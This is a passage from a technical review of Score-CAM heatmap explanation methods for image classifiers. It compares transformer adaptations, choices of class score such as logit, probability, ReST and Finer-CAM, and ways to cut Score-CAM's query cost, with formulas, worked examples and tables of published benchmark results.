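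The same paper compares both variants with Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet images. The insertion and deletion results are for VGG-16.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average Drop: VGG-16 / ResNet / SqueezeNet (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 48.22 | 9.92 | 66.03 / 64.23 / 13.42 |
| SS-CAM | 45.92 | 11.46 | 79.15 / 64.53 / 12.06 |
| IS-CAM | 48.13 | 9.92 | 63.30 / 64.85 / 13.00 |

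On this evidence, SS-CAM and IS-CAM gain very little from using ten or more times as many queries as Score-CAM. IS-CAM matched Score-CAM on insertion and deletion. Its advantage was mainly in Average Drop, where it was ahead on two of the three networks by at most 2.7 points. SS-CAM did worse than Score-CAM on every VGG-16 measure in the table. The biomedical survey describes both methods as more stable than Score-CAM, but neither original paper measured how much the heatmaps change when the image changes slightly.

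### Masks from patch tokens

A vision transformer has no convolutional channels to make masks from. ViT-B/16, a common version, cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers. It adds one class token that doesn't correspond to any patch. In each block, a mechanism called attention passes information between all the tokens, and the final classifier uses only the class token.

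ViT-CX takes the same entry from each of the 196 patch tokens, for example the fifth number in each list, and arranges these values in a 14 by 14 grid. The 768 entries give 768 grids, which the method enlarges and rescales like activation maps. Xie and colleagues usually take the tokens from the attention module of the last block, but other choices are possible, so the name of a CAM method does not specify what it computes on a transformer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) distinguishes methods that use token features from those that use attention maps, individual parts of the attention mechanism or the running sum that carries tokens between blocks.

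The masks that ViT-CX obtains from ViT-B/16 are very similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 over the ImageNet validation set. ViT-CX merges similar masks, which reduces their number from 768 to about 63 per image. The noise correction takes two queries per mask, so a heatmap needs about 126 queries. Xie and colleagues found much more variety among ResNet-50's maps and advise against merging them because that would lose information.

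A second difference concerns the scores. Transformers can often recognise an object from any of several small patches, so many masked images score close to 1. Let $\mu$ be the average score and $\beta_i$ the amount by which mask $M_i$ differs from it. If the heatmap is the sum of the masks weighted by their scores, its value at pixel $x$ is

$$S(x)=\sum_i\beta_iM_i(x)+\mu\sum_iM_i(x)$$

When the differences are small, the second term dominates. It measures how much the masks cover a pixel, regardless of the class. If every masked image scored 0.98, a pixel with twice the coverage of another would look twice as important. The same failure occurred in the worked example with logits of 6.0, 5.8 and 5.7, where the heatmap was close to a plain average of the maps. RISE corrects for this by dividing by each pixel's coverage, and ViT-CX includes a similar correction, but Score-CAM does not.

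ViT-CX beat a direct adaptation of Score-CAM in four published examples, but the margins varied widely. For a dogsled, ViT-CX scored 0.884 on insertion and 0.078 on deletion, against 0.421 and 0.698 for the adaptation. For a vine snake, the two methods were almost equal, with insertion scores of 0.603 and 0.598 and deletion scores of 0.106 and 0.108. The direct adaptation looks better on Average Drop. Mitra and colleagues measured 19.31% for Score-CAM on ViT-B/16, against 48.99% for Grad-CAM and 6.52% for ScoreCAM++. However, they reported only Average Drop and its two companion measures for this network, and a heatmap that leaves most of the image visible can do well on those.

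Token values also differ from activation maps in that zero has no clear meaning. After a ReLU, zero means that the channel detected nothing. An entry in a token can be negative, and a large negative value may carry as much information as a large positive one. Rescaling sets the lowest value to 0, so the mask may hide the patches to which the entry responded most. In the goldfish example, the fish had the lowest values. Tanh keeps the sign, but multiplying a pixel by a negative number inverts its colour relative to the average.

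A token is also less certain to describe its own patch. Tokens do keep information about their position, because each block adds its result to the token instead of replacing it. But *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) showed that evidence for a class need not be in the tokens over the object. The study applied each network's final classification step to individual patch tokens and compared the average scores over the object and the background. The object scored higher in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16, but in only 1.4% for DeiT-S/16, a similar classifier with a different training procedure, and 2.0% for a version of CLIP. The classifiers that usually scored the background higher were still accurate. The paper also proved that a small transformer can implement the same optimal classification rule whether the object or the background tokens score higher.

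They did not test masking methods, which have some protection against this problem. ViT-CX applies each mask to the image, so a mask that keeps only the background should get a low score if it actually hides the object. Still, the location of high token values is a weaker basis for choosing a mask than the location of high activations in a convolutional network.

Transformers, unlike convolutional networks, can process an image with patches left out altogether. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) removes tokens after their positions have been encoded but before the first block. The network processes only the remaining tokens, so there is no grey area, blur or noise that could distort its prediction. The method collects the grids from all blocks and groups them into 1,024 masks. Each mask keeps the 98 patches with the highest values, half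 of the image, so no mask can score better by showing a larger area. The heatmap is the sum of the masks weighted by class probability and divided by coverage.

Englebert and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet images with ViT-Base and DeiT-Base, and report better results than earlier transformer methods on several measures, including insertion, deletion and the pointing game. They ran the insertion and deletion tests with four different backgrounds, so the result is less likely to depend on any one of them. Half an image contains only content from the photograph, though it is still an unusual input for a network trained on complete images.

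Removing patch tokens fully hides those patches from the network only if it is done early. *DD-CAM* (2026) intervenes on patch tokens only at the input to the last block and always keeps the class token. By then the class token has drawn on every patch in the earlier blocks, so hiding a patch at that point removes only the information the last block would have taken from it.

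## Which class score to read: logit, probability or difference between classes

Score-CAM runs each masked image through the network and reads one number from the output. The target class's logit and its probability can rank the same masks differently, and the choice between them matters most when a user compares heatmaps for two classes. Wang and colleagues compared the "bicycle" and "person" heatmaps for a photograph labelled "bicycle" that a network had classified as "person". They concluded that the person in the picture had interfered with the classification, since people appear in most of the training photographs of bicycles. Such a comparison is useful only if the heatmap changes with the target class, a property called class discrimination.

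### The case for each score

Wang and colleagues preferred "post-softmax" scores because raw logits did not separate the tiger cat from the boxer. Score-CAM also located the tiger cat when VGG-16 gave it a probability of only 0.2%, so a low probability doesn't necessarily prevent the method from locating a class. If the cat's probability is 2% under one mask and 0.1% under another, the first map still gets 20 times the weight of the second.

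Desai and Ramaswamy chose logits over probabilities for Ablation-CAM because a class's probability can change when only the logits of other classes have changed. They also found heatmaps based on probabilities less trustworthy.

Logits also have a weakness, which Lerma and Lucas describe for gradient-based methods. Two networks can produce the same probabilities for each image but different logits, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The usual loss function depends only on the probabilities, so training does not rule this out.

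The same problem affects Score-CAM. In the earlier example, the logits for "dog" were 6, 4 and 3 under the dog, ball and grass masks, which gave weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Suppose a second network adds 3 to every class's logit for the image under the ball mask. The logits for "dog" become 6, 7 and 3, and the weights become 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01. The heatmap moves to the ball, although both networks assign the same class probabilities to each masked image.

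Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients. This exception doesn't apply to Score-CAM because it doesn't use gradients, but its weights will still be nearly equal if the probabilities are all close to 1.

### An example with three classes

Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a boxer dog, and the network has three classes: "tiger cat", "boxer" and "sofa". The target class is "tiger cat".

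| Input | Logit for "tiger cat" | Logit for "boxer" | Logit for "sofa" | Probability of "tiger cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 4 | 6 | 0 | 12% |
| Only the cat visible | 4 | 2 | 0 | 87% |
| Only the boxer visible | 4 | 6 | 0 | 12% |
| Blank image | 1 | 0 | 0 | 58% |

Hiding the boxer leaves the cat's logit at 4 but lowers the boxer's from 6 to 2, so the probability of "tiger cat" rises from 12% to 87%. An image showing only the boxer also gets a logit of 4 for "tiger cat", because the boxer shares features such as fur with the cat. With logits, the two maps therefore get equal weights and the heatmap covers both animals. With probabilities, the cat's map gets about seven times the weight of the boxer's, which is useful if the user wants to know which part of the picture favours "tiger cat" over "boxer".

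A photograph of a boxer alone on a carpet has logits of 1, 6 and 0, which give "tiger cat" a probability of 0.7%. A mask that shows only the carpet gives logits of 1, 0 and 0, the same as a blank image, and raises the probability to 58%. The cat's logit has again stayed the same while the boxer's has fallen, but this time the rise is misleading, because nothing in the carpet supports "tiger cat". The probability rose because the mask hid the dog, but Score-CAM gives the weight to the carpet, which the mask shows.

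The paper's definition of channel-wise increase of confidence solves this problem by subtracting the probability for the blank image. The carpet then gets a weight of 0, while in the first photograph the cat gets 0.29 and the boxer −0.46. But the libraries that weight maps by plain probability leave out this subtraction, and the softmax across channels cancels it.

The third class can cause the opposite error. If the grey area around the visible cat raised the logit for "sofa" to 6, the probability of "tiger cat" would fall from 87% to 12%, even though its logit would still be 4. Desai and Ramaswamy's objection applies to both errors.

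### ReST: adding the logit to the log-probability

Cai showed why probabilities can separate two classes in Grad-CAM. Let $E_c$ be the Grad-CAM heatmap for class $c$ computed from the logit, before the ReLU. The heatmap computed from the probability is then

$$E_c^{\text{prob}}=p^c\sum_{k\neq c}p^k\,(E_c-E_k)$$

Using the probability therefore compares the target with every other class, and the most likely of those classes have the most influence. If the network assigns nearly all the probability to "boxer", the "tiger cat" heatmap is approximately the cat's logit heatmap minus the boxer's, so regions that give both classes equal support disappear. This derivation depends on the gradient, so it does not apply to Score-CAM.

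The whole sum vanishes when the softmax saturates, as it did for the axolotl. Cai's remedy is the Residual Softmax Target-Class score, or ReST, which adds the logit to the logarithm of the probability:

$$U_{\text{ReST}}=y^c+\ln p^c$$

With this score, Grad-CAM's heatmap before the ReLU becomes

$$E_c^{\text{ReST}}=E_c+\sum_{k\neq c}p^k\,(E_c-E_k)$$

The first term remains when the sum vanishes. In Cai's examples, ReST marked the axolotl that the probability had missed. It also marked the tiger cat without the boxer, whereas the logit had marked both.

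Taking the logarithm of the probability does not by itself change Grad-CAM's displayed heatmap, because it only divides the gradient by $p^c$, which is the same for every map. This explains why Lerma and Lucas could barely see a difference between probabilities and log-probabilities in their Grad-CAM example.

Other classes affect ReST's result least when the network is most confident. If the target has a probability of 99%, the other classes' heatmaps have a combined weight of only 0.01, so the result is almost the same as with the logit. ReST also partly shares the problem that Lerma and Lucas found with logits, since adding the same amount to every logit changes its first term.

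Cai compared the three scores using Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, with the network's predicted class as the target. Complexity measures how much of the heatmap is bright, and the combined score also rewards heatmaps that stay similar when recomputed on the masked image. (The ReST row in Cai's own comparison repeats ShapleyCAM's results, so the row below uses Grad-CAM's from the main experiment, which differ by less than 0.2 points.)

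| Score | Average Drop (lower is better) | Drop after hiding (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | Combined score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 30.20 | 42.20 | 27.58 | 77.80 |
| Probability | 32.55 | 38.89 | 28.87 | 76.38 |
| ReST | 18.73 | 51.89 | 38.84 | 77.10 |

ReST has a large lead on the first two measures, but its heatmaps are much brighter overall, which helps in both tests. The plain logit is slightly ahead on the combined score, which penalises complexity. ReST's large lead over the other two scores is surprising, because its heatmap before the ReLU is a weighted sum of theirs. Some other setting may have differed between the experiments.

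ReST has a different effect in Score-CAM because the softmax across channels exponentiates each score, and $\exp(y^c+\ln p^c)=e^{y^c}p^c$. ReST therefore multiplies two weights already in use, the exponential of the logit and the class probability. For the dog, ball and grass masks, with a rival logit of 5, the weights change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. Cai reports that Score-CAM with ReST occasionally failed to produce a meaningful heatmap on VGG-16, and suspects that the change of score is the cause. Such concentrated weights could explain the failures, because a few maps may then determine the whole heatmap.

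### Finer-CAM: subtracting a similar class

Probabilities and ReST compare the target with all other classes at once. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose which class to compare the target with. The method is meant for fine-grained classification, such as telling bird species apart, where similar classes have similar parameters in the final linear layer. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, Grad-CAM produced almost the same heatmap for the blue grosbeak class as for the grandala, another blue bird. Both heatmaps covered the blue body, although the main visible difference between the species is in the wings.

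Finer-CAM replaces the target's logit with $y^c-\gamma y^d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. In Grad-CAM, this amounts to subtracting one set of weights from another:

$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

At $\gamma=0$, the method is ordinary Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues used $\gamma=0.6$ and averaged the results over three similar classes. They subtracted the weights before applying the ReLU because subtracting two finished heatmaps gave noisy results. With only two classes and $\gamma=1$, the score $y^c-y^d$ ranks masked images in the same order as the probability but, unlike the probability, does not level off when the network is confident.

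The version for Score-CAM is

$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=f^c(X\odot H^k)-\gamma f^d(X\odot H^k)-f^c(X_b)$$

where $f$ is the logit. In the three-class example, with "boxer" as the rival and $\gamma=0.6$, the cat's map gets a weight of $4-1.2-1=1.8$, the boxer's gets $4-3.6-1=-0.6$ and the carpet's gets $1-0-1=0$. The cat counts for the class, the boxer counts against it and the carpet has no effect. The carpet's weight is exactly zero only because the blank image's logit for "boxer" is zero. The formula subtracts the target's baseline score but not the rival's, so any other value would shift every weight by the same amount.

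Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of bird photographs and one of cars, using classifiers built on CLIP's image network. They hid the 5% of pixels with the highest heatmap values, then subtracted the fall in the most similar class's probability from the fall in the target's probability. A larger relative drop is better.

| Method | Birds-525 | CUB-200 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.174 | 0.101 | 0.055 |
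| Grad-CAM with Finer-CAM | 0.192 | 0.112 | 0.060 |
| Score-CAM | 0.151 | 0.090 | 0.051 |
| Score-CAM with Finer-CAM | 0.163 | 0.098 | 0.054 |

Finer-CAM improved Grad-CAM by 9 to 11% and Score-CAM by 6 to 9%. Even with Finer-CAM, Score-CAM scored lower than plain Grad-CAM on all three datasets. Finer-CAM also increased the share of heat inside the labelled boxes for both methods.

The relative drop favors heatmaps that separate the target from a similar class, as Finer-CAM's score is designed to do. On the ordinary deletion test, which measures only the target's probability, Finer-CAM changed the results by at most 0.003. Zhang and colleagues argue that this test is unsuitable because it removes the whole image step by step, while Finer-CAM marks small details. The results support the claim that Finer-CAM finds distinguishing features, but don't show that it is better at finding everything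 that supports the class.

The choice of rival affects both the heatmap and its score. For an Andean siskin, plain Grad-CAM marked the yellow neck and chest. Finer-CAM marked the wing when the rival was the Patagonian sierra finch, the head when it was the canary and the back when it was the bananaquit. On Birds-525, the relative drop for Grad-CAM was 0.198 with the network's second most likely class as the rival, 0.178 with the third and 0.174 with the fourth. The last of these was no better than using no rival. The test always uses the most similar class, so a low score for a distant rival does not mean that its heatmap is wrong. Eshghi and colleagues say that choosing the rival is Finer-CAM's remaining challenge and that the method works best when the two classes look alike.

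### Class discrimination with positive weights

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested whether a method's heatmaps differ between classes. It compared the heatmaps for each image's two most likely classes and measured how many of the top 5% of pixels they shared. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below half. On ImageNet, Score-CAM passed on ConvNeXt, DenseNet and ResNet but failed on VGG, the type of network on which Wang and colleagues had separated the cat from the dog. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet.

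This is favourable evidence for Score-CAM, but two random selections of 5% of the pixels would also pass comfortably, since they would share only about 5% of their pixels. Williamson and colleagues describe the regions Score-CAM marks in their example pictures as often identical or absent. If absent regions were common, they might have lowered the measured overlap.

Their own method, CASE, removes from the target's gradient the part it shares with the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with the target. CASE passed on all four networks. But the features that distinguish two classes do not always contribute most to the target's probability. On VGG, hiding CASE's top pixels lowered the class probability by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.147 for Score-CAM.

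The weights in Score-CAM's pseudocode are all positive, so every class's heatmap has some heat wherever any map is active. The heated area is therefore the same for "tiger cat", "boxer" and every other class, and only the distribution of heat within it changes. Score-CAM can still be class-discriminative in the sense that the cat is hotter in the "tiger cat" heatmap than in the "boxer" heatmap. But it cannot show that the dog counts against "tiger cat", whether the score is a logit, a probability or Finer-CAM's difference, unless the implementation drops the softmax across channels.

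Score-CAM also cannot return an empty heatmap for a class absent from the picture. Cai tested several gradient-based methods on a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer. The target class was "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, chosen because the network ranked it least likely. Grad-CAM marked essentially nothing, while Grad-CAM++ and other methods that discard negative values before adding up the maps still marked the animals. Score-CAM was not tested, but with positive weights it would also have to mark something.

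## Why Score-CAM is slow, and how the number of queries is cut

Score-CAM runs the network on a separate masked image for every activation map, while Grad-CAM gets all its weights from one backward pass. Score-CAM can therefore take a few seconds on a single photograph where Grad-CAM takes a few hundredths of a second, and more than a day on a large collection where Grad-CAM takes half an hour. Most faster variants of Score-CAM reduce the number of masked images, and some run only part of the network for each query.

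### One query per channel

Score-CAM takes 513 forward passes to produce one heatmap on VGG-16 and 2,049 on ResNet-50, including the first pass on the original image. It takes one more if the program subtracts a baseline score.

Score-CAM's total computation depends on both the number of passes and the computation in each pass. One pass through VGG-16 takes about 15 billion multiply-and-add operations, four times as many as ResNet-50's 3.8 billion, but VGG-16 needs only a quarter as many passes because it has a quarter as many channels. A Score-CAM heatmap therefore takes about 7.8 trillion operations on either network.

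Grad-CAM's backward pass stops at the target layer. When the target is ResNet-50's final activation maps, this pass covers only global average pooling (GAP) and the linear layer, so nearly all the computation is in the forward pass. A backward pass through a whole network, by contrast, takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which introduces a method based on Shapley values, therefore warns against directly comparing counts of forward passes with the backward passes of gradient-based methods.

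Explaining one class for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50 takes $50{,}000\times2{,}049$, or about 102 million, forward passes with Score-CAM, while Grad-CAM takes 50,000 forward passes and as many short backward passes. In the run by Cai described earlier, Score-CAM took at least 64 times as long as Grad-CAM, which is far less than the 2,000-fold difference in forward passes.

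Batching probably explains much of this discrepancy. A graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once, and a single small image leaves much of it idle, so several images together may take little longer than one. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode therefore groups the masked images into batches. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced Group-CAM, measured 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and 2.46 seconds for Score-CAM, or 1.2 milliseconds per Score-CAM pass. If every pass had taken as long as a Grad-CAM heatmap, Score-CAM would have needed about a minute.

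Batching shortens the wait, but the number of operations stays the same and memory use rises. In single precision, a masked image of 224 by 224 pixels occupies 0.6 MB, and ResNet-50's first layer produces another 3.2 MB of activation maps from it. Processing all 2,048 masked images together would take nearly 8 GB for the images and these maps alone. By default, tf-keras-vis sends 32 masked images at a time through the network, but it creates all 2,048 beforehand, which still takes about 1.2 GB of memory for one photograph.

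### Running only the later layers

Ablation-CAM also makes one query per channel, but its queries can take much less computation. Score-CAM changes the pixels, so every layer has to process the new image. Ablation-CAM zeroes an activation map in the target layer. This doesn't affect earlier layers, so a program can store the target layer's activation maps from the first pass and start each query from them.

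In VGG-16, only the fully connected layers and one pooling step follow the last convolutional layer. They take about 124 million multiply-and-add operations, less than 1% of a full pass, so all 512 ablation queries together take about as much computation as four full passes. In ResNet-50, each query takes little more than the linear layer's 2 million operations, so all 2,048 queries together take about as much as one full pass. With a GAP head, even these queries are unnecessary, because the weights can be calculated from the first pass with simple arithmetic, as shown earlier. The saving shrinks if the user chooses an earlier target layer, because more of the network has to run again.

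Some programs don't use this. They replace the target layer with one that zeroes a channel and then run the whole network, recomputing the earlier layers every time. This makes Ablation-CAM almost as slow as Score-CAM.

### Scoring fewer channels

The simplest way to speed up Score-CAM is to ignore most of the channels. Faster Score-CAM, also called Score-CAM-Fast and implemented in the tf-keras-vis library, runs Score-CAM on only the $N$ activation maps with the largest standard deviations. According to the library's documentation, a larger $N$ takes longer but gives clearer images.

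The standard deviation is high for maps with strong, concentrated activations, whatever the target class. In the earlier example, it is 1.5 for the dog map, 1.64 for the ball map and 1 for the grass map. With $N=1$, the method would keep only the ball map, so the heatmap would mark the ball even though the target class is "dog". With $N=2$, it would keep the ball and dog maps, and the dog map could then receive a higher weight in the scoring step.

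If the user submits several photographs at once, tf-keras-vis pools the channels it selected for each one and scores the whole pool for all of them. The heatmap for one photograph can therefore depend on which others are in the batch.

Descriptions of the method also vary. *VR-FuseNet* (2025), which classifies retinal photographs, weights each selected map by its share of the total variance. This formula contains no class score, so taken literally it would produce the same heatmap for every class and require no queries. *VR-FuseNet* also warns that a small $N$ may exclude useful features and a large $N$ may bring back redundant ones.

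In *A Deep Learning-Based Approach for Explainable Microsatellite Instability Detection in Gastrointestinal Malignancies* (2025), Ciardiello, Agnello and colleagues used Score-CAM-Fast on microscope images of tumours. They describe its shortcut only as approximation, sampling or clustering. Its heatmaps had an image similarity score of 0.93 against Grad-CAM's for one class of tumour and 0.62 for the other, where 1 means identical. The study did not compare these heatmaps with those from the full Score-CAM, so the results don't show how much the shortcut loses.

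Chen and colleagues chose channels by gradient instead. Their method, gScoreCAM, was designed for CLIP. It runs one forward and one backward pass and averages the gradient over each activation map, as Grad-CAM does. It then runs Score-CAM on only the 300 channels with the highest averages, out of 3,072. The selection depends on the caption, which serves as the target class in CLIP. In the earlier dog example, with linear parameters of 3, 1 and −0.5, gScoreCAM would select the dog map first.

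Chen and colleagues measured the loss of quality by drawing a box around the main hot region of each heatmap and counting how often the box matched the labelled object. The percentages below are for ImageNet-v2, whose photographs mostly show one main object, and COCO, whose scenes are more crowded.

| Channels scored | ImageNet-v2 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the highest gradients | 49.83 | 15.72 |
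| 100 with the highest gradients | 54.97 | 19.25 |
| 300 with the highest gradients | 56.61 | 20.83 |
| 500 with the highest gradients | 57.38 | 20.89 |
| 300 at random | 55.12 | 18.55 |
| All 3,072 (Score-CAM) | 57.78 | 20.43 |
| None (Grad-CAM) | 38.90 | 11.59 |

Even 300 random channels came within three points of the full method on both datasets, so many of the 3,072 channels seem redundant for this purpose. Choosing channels by gradient recovered most of the remaining loss on ImageNet-v2 and slightly surpassed Score-CAM on COCO. Small differences may be noise, since 200 channels did worse on ImageNet-v2 than 100. gScoreCAM was better on small objects and Score-CAM on large ones.

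Dropping channels also changes the weights of the remaining ones. With a softmax across 3,072 channels, one map gets half the total weight if its masked image scores about 8.0 logits higher than each of the others, but with 300 channels a lead of 5.7 is enough. Dropping channels therefore concentrates the heatmap on fewer maps, which may be one reason why gScoreCAM's heatmaps were slightly less noisy.

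The drawback of this selection is that it again relies on gradients to choose channels. If saturation has flattened the gradient of an important channel, gScoreCAM may discard the channel before scoring it. Chen and colleagues' box test measures localisation and would not necessarily show that an important channel had been discarded.

### Merging channels

Another option is to combine several activation maps into one mask. Group-CAM divides the channels into 32 groups of neighbours, which gives 64 channels per group in ResNet-50. Within each group, it multiplies the maps by their Grad-CAM weights, adds them up and applies a ReLU. It then sets the lowest 70% of the cells to zero, and rescales and enlarges the result to form a mask. Each mask's weight is the score of the masked image minus the score of a fully blurred image, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the masks.

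With a single group, the result is Grad-CAM's heatmap with its weaker cells removed. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of groups on VGG-19 and measured the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better. This difference rose from 50.51 with one group to 53.07 with four, 54.17 with 32 and 54.56 with 256. Going from 32 to 256 groups takes eight times as many queries and gains only 0.4 points.

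Training assigns channels to positions in a layer arbitrarily, so neighbouring channels need not respond to related patterns. A group may contain one map for a dog's face and another for a fence, and both then get the same score. In Chen and colleagues' box test on COCO, Group-CAM scored 13.06% and Score-CAM 20.43% on the version of CLIP with 3,072 channels. On a smaller version with 2,560 channels, Group-CAM scored 1.29%, Score-CAM 21.31% and Grad-CAM 9.86%. Group-CAM's good results on ordinary ImageNet classifiers therefore don't carry over to every network.

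*Cluster-CAM* merges maps that resemble one another. It uses k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each map to the nearest cluster average and then recomputes the averages. With six clusters, the method needs only six queries. It keeps the average map with the highest score, $\tilde A^{\max}$, and subtracts the one with the lowest score, $\tilde A^{\min}$:

$$L=\beta\tilde A^{\max}-(1-\beta)\tilde A^{\min}$$

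The constant $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. The other four clusters do not appear in the heatmap.

Because only the order of the scores matters, the heatmap is the same whether the scores are far apart or nearly equal. If the dog, ball and grass maps each formed a cluster, logits of 6, 4 and 3 would give the dog map minus the grass map, and so would logits of 6.0, 5.8 and 5.7. This avoids the flat mixture of maps that Score-CAM produces when scores are close. But the method always subtracts the lowest-scoring cluster, even if that cluster supports the class almost as strongly as the highest-scoring one.

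*Cluster-CAM* reports an average drop in confidence of 11.60% when the image is masked with the finished heatmap, slightly better than Score-CAM's 12.21%. In the example pictures, however, the heatmaps changed visibly as the number of clusters varied from two to eight. On AlexNet, very small and very large numbers could both make the heatmaps incoherent, although two clusters worked best for a picture of beer. Xie and colleagues' earlier-mentioned advice against merging ResNet-50's maps is another reason to be cautious about clustering.

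According to Eshghi and colleagues, Ablation-CAM++ groups activation maps recursively to reduce the number of ablations, but grouping can smooth away fine details. Grouping may also help with redundant channels, as it does in FD-CAM.

### Masking positions inside the network

Recipro-CAM makes one query for each position in the target layer instead of one for each channel. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) explains that the method multiplies the activation maps by spatial masks, each keeping one position and setting the rest to zero. The network's score for what remains becomes the heatmap's value at that position. ResNet-50's last maps have 7 by 7 cells, so the method needs 49 queries instead of 2,048, and each query runs only the later layers. Eshghi and colleagues cite a 148-fold speed-up over Score-CAM.

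With a GAP head, even these 49 queries are unnecessary if the score is a logit. Keeping only position $(i,j)$ sets every other term in the average to zero. Apart from the linear layer's constant term, which is the same everywhere, the remaining logit is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

This equals the original CAM heatmap's value at that position divided by the number of cells. On ResNet-50's final maps, Recipro-CAM would therefore reproduce CAM, which needs only one forward pass. Recipro-CAM's queries can add information only when nonlinear layers follow the target layer or when the score is a probability.

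Moving the target layer one stage earlier in ResNet-50, where there are 1,024 maps of 14 by 14 cells, halves the number of Score-CAM queries but raises the number for Recipro-CAM from 49 to 196. Each Recipro-CAM query also takes longer because the last stage has to run as well, but the heatmap has four times as many cells.

Recipro-CAM is a retention method that keeps one position at a time, so it can miss evidence that depends on several positions, as in the earlier bicycle example.

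### Replacing the queries with gradients or training

*CF-CAM* (He, Pan and Yao, 2025) uses gradients for the weights and clusters the channels to reduce noise. The quarter of the channels with the strongest activations keep their own gradients. The DBSCAN algorithm groups the remaining channels by similarity and discards those that fit no group. CF-CAM then smooths the gradients across each group, averages them over the map and converts the averages into weights with a softmax. It does not query the model with masked images, so it is closer to Grad-CAM than to Score-CAM.

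He and colleagues tested CF-CAM on a ResNet-50 trained to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. CF-CAM's Average Drop was 26.97% in their main comparison and 26.47% elsewhere in the paper, compared with 27.85% for Score-CAM and 27.11% for Ablation-CAM. CF-CAM also had the best insertion and deletion scores. But the test set contains only about 66 of the dataset's 662 images, so differences of less than a percentage point are weak evidence.

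*LFI-CAM* (2021) adds a branch to the network that learns during training how important each activation map is, so a heatmap needs only the ordinary forward pass. Like the original CAM, it requires a modified network, and it cannot explain an existing classifier without further training.

### Measured running times

The table gives average times per heatmap in seconds. Zhang and colleagues used the RTX 2080 Ti, Chen and colleagues the GTX 1080 Ti, and He and colleagues the RTX 3090. The RTX 3070 times come from *Cluster-CAM*, which doesn't state the unit or the network. Seconds are the plausible unit, and the paper's 256 channels match AlexNet.

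| Method | ResNet-50, RTX 2080 Ti | CLIP (3,072 channels), GTX 1080 Ti | AlexNet (probably), RTX 3070 | ResNet-50, RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.08 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | – | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Score-CAM | 2.46 | 55.75 | 4.65 | 9.28 |
| Ablation-CAM | – | – | 2.21 | 8.78 |
| RISE | 38.23 | 166.57 | – | – |
| gScoreCAM | – | 7.40 | – | – |
| Group-CAM | 0.09 | 1.99 | – | – |
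| Cluster-CAM | – | – | 0.38 | – |
| CF-CAM | – | – | – | 0.71 |

Only times in the same column are comparable. Score-CAM took almost four times as long on the RTX 3090 as on the older RTX 2080 Ti with the same type of network, so the software or the batching must have differed. He and colleagues report a batch size of 1. If this means that the network processed the masked images one at a time, it would explain much of the difference.

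In the CLIP column, running time is roughly proportional to the number of forward passes. Score-CAM made 3,073 passes, RISE 8,001 and gScoreCAM 301, at 18, 21 and 25 milliseconds per pass respectively. gScoreCAM used about a tenth as many passes as Score-CAM and was 7.5 times as fast, which Chen and colleagues round to eight.

When a method makes very few queries, other steps can take up much of its running time. Cluster-CAM made 43 times fewer queries than Score-CAM but was only 12 times as fast. At Score-CAM's time per query, Cluster-CAM's six queries would take about 0.11 seconds, so clustering and other overhead probably took up most of its 0.38-second running time. CF-CAM makes no queries, yet it took about 50 times as long as Grad-CAM++. When He and colleagues clustered all the channels instead of setting the strongest quarter aside, the time rose from 0.71 to 1.13 seconds.

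Ablation-CAM took about half as long as Score-CAM in one column and almost as long in the other, so it saved much less time than is possible on either network. Both programs probably reran the earlier layers for every channel. He and colleagues also report 0.17 seconds for IS-CAM, which is 50 times shorter than Score-CAM's time. The original IS-CAM makes at least ten times as many queries as Score-CAM, so their version must have worked differently.

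Group-CAM's speed-up also depends on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues found it about 27 times as fast as Score-CAM, but Dekdegue and colleagues found it only eight times as fast on ImageNet images, taking 0.50 seconds against Score-CAM's 4.04. Their own Fusion-CAM, which needs a complete Score-CAM heatmap, took 4.22 seconds.

### When the cost matters

Score-CAM's slowness matters most when someone needs many heatmaps. At the speeds in the first column, a one-minute video at 25 frames per second would take about an hour with Score-CAM, a little over two minutes with Group-CAM and 45 seconds with Grad-CAM. Only Grad-CAM would keep up with live video. Using heatmaps during training is even more demanding, because the network changes as it learns and old heatmaps go out of date. Zhang and colleagues used Group-CAM's heatmaps to alter training images while fine-tuning a classifier, which would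 be hard to do at Score-CAM's two seconds per image.

Variants that average over several altered versions of each masked image, such as IS-CAM, are even slower because they need more passes through the network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* describes IS-CAM's extra passes as a barrier to using it in real time or on limited hardware.

A wait of a few seconds rarely matters for a single photograph or X-ray. Comparing classes doesn't have to add queries, because Score-CAM's masks do not depend on the target class and each query returns the scores of all classes. A program that stores these scores can produce a heatmap for every class from the same 2,048 queries. Grad-CAM needs another backward pass for each class, though this takes little time on ResNet-50. In gScoreCAM and Group-CAM, the masks depend on the gradient for the target class, so a new class requires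 new queries.

### Access to the network

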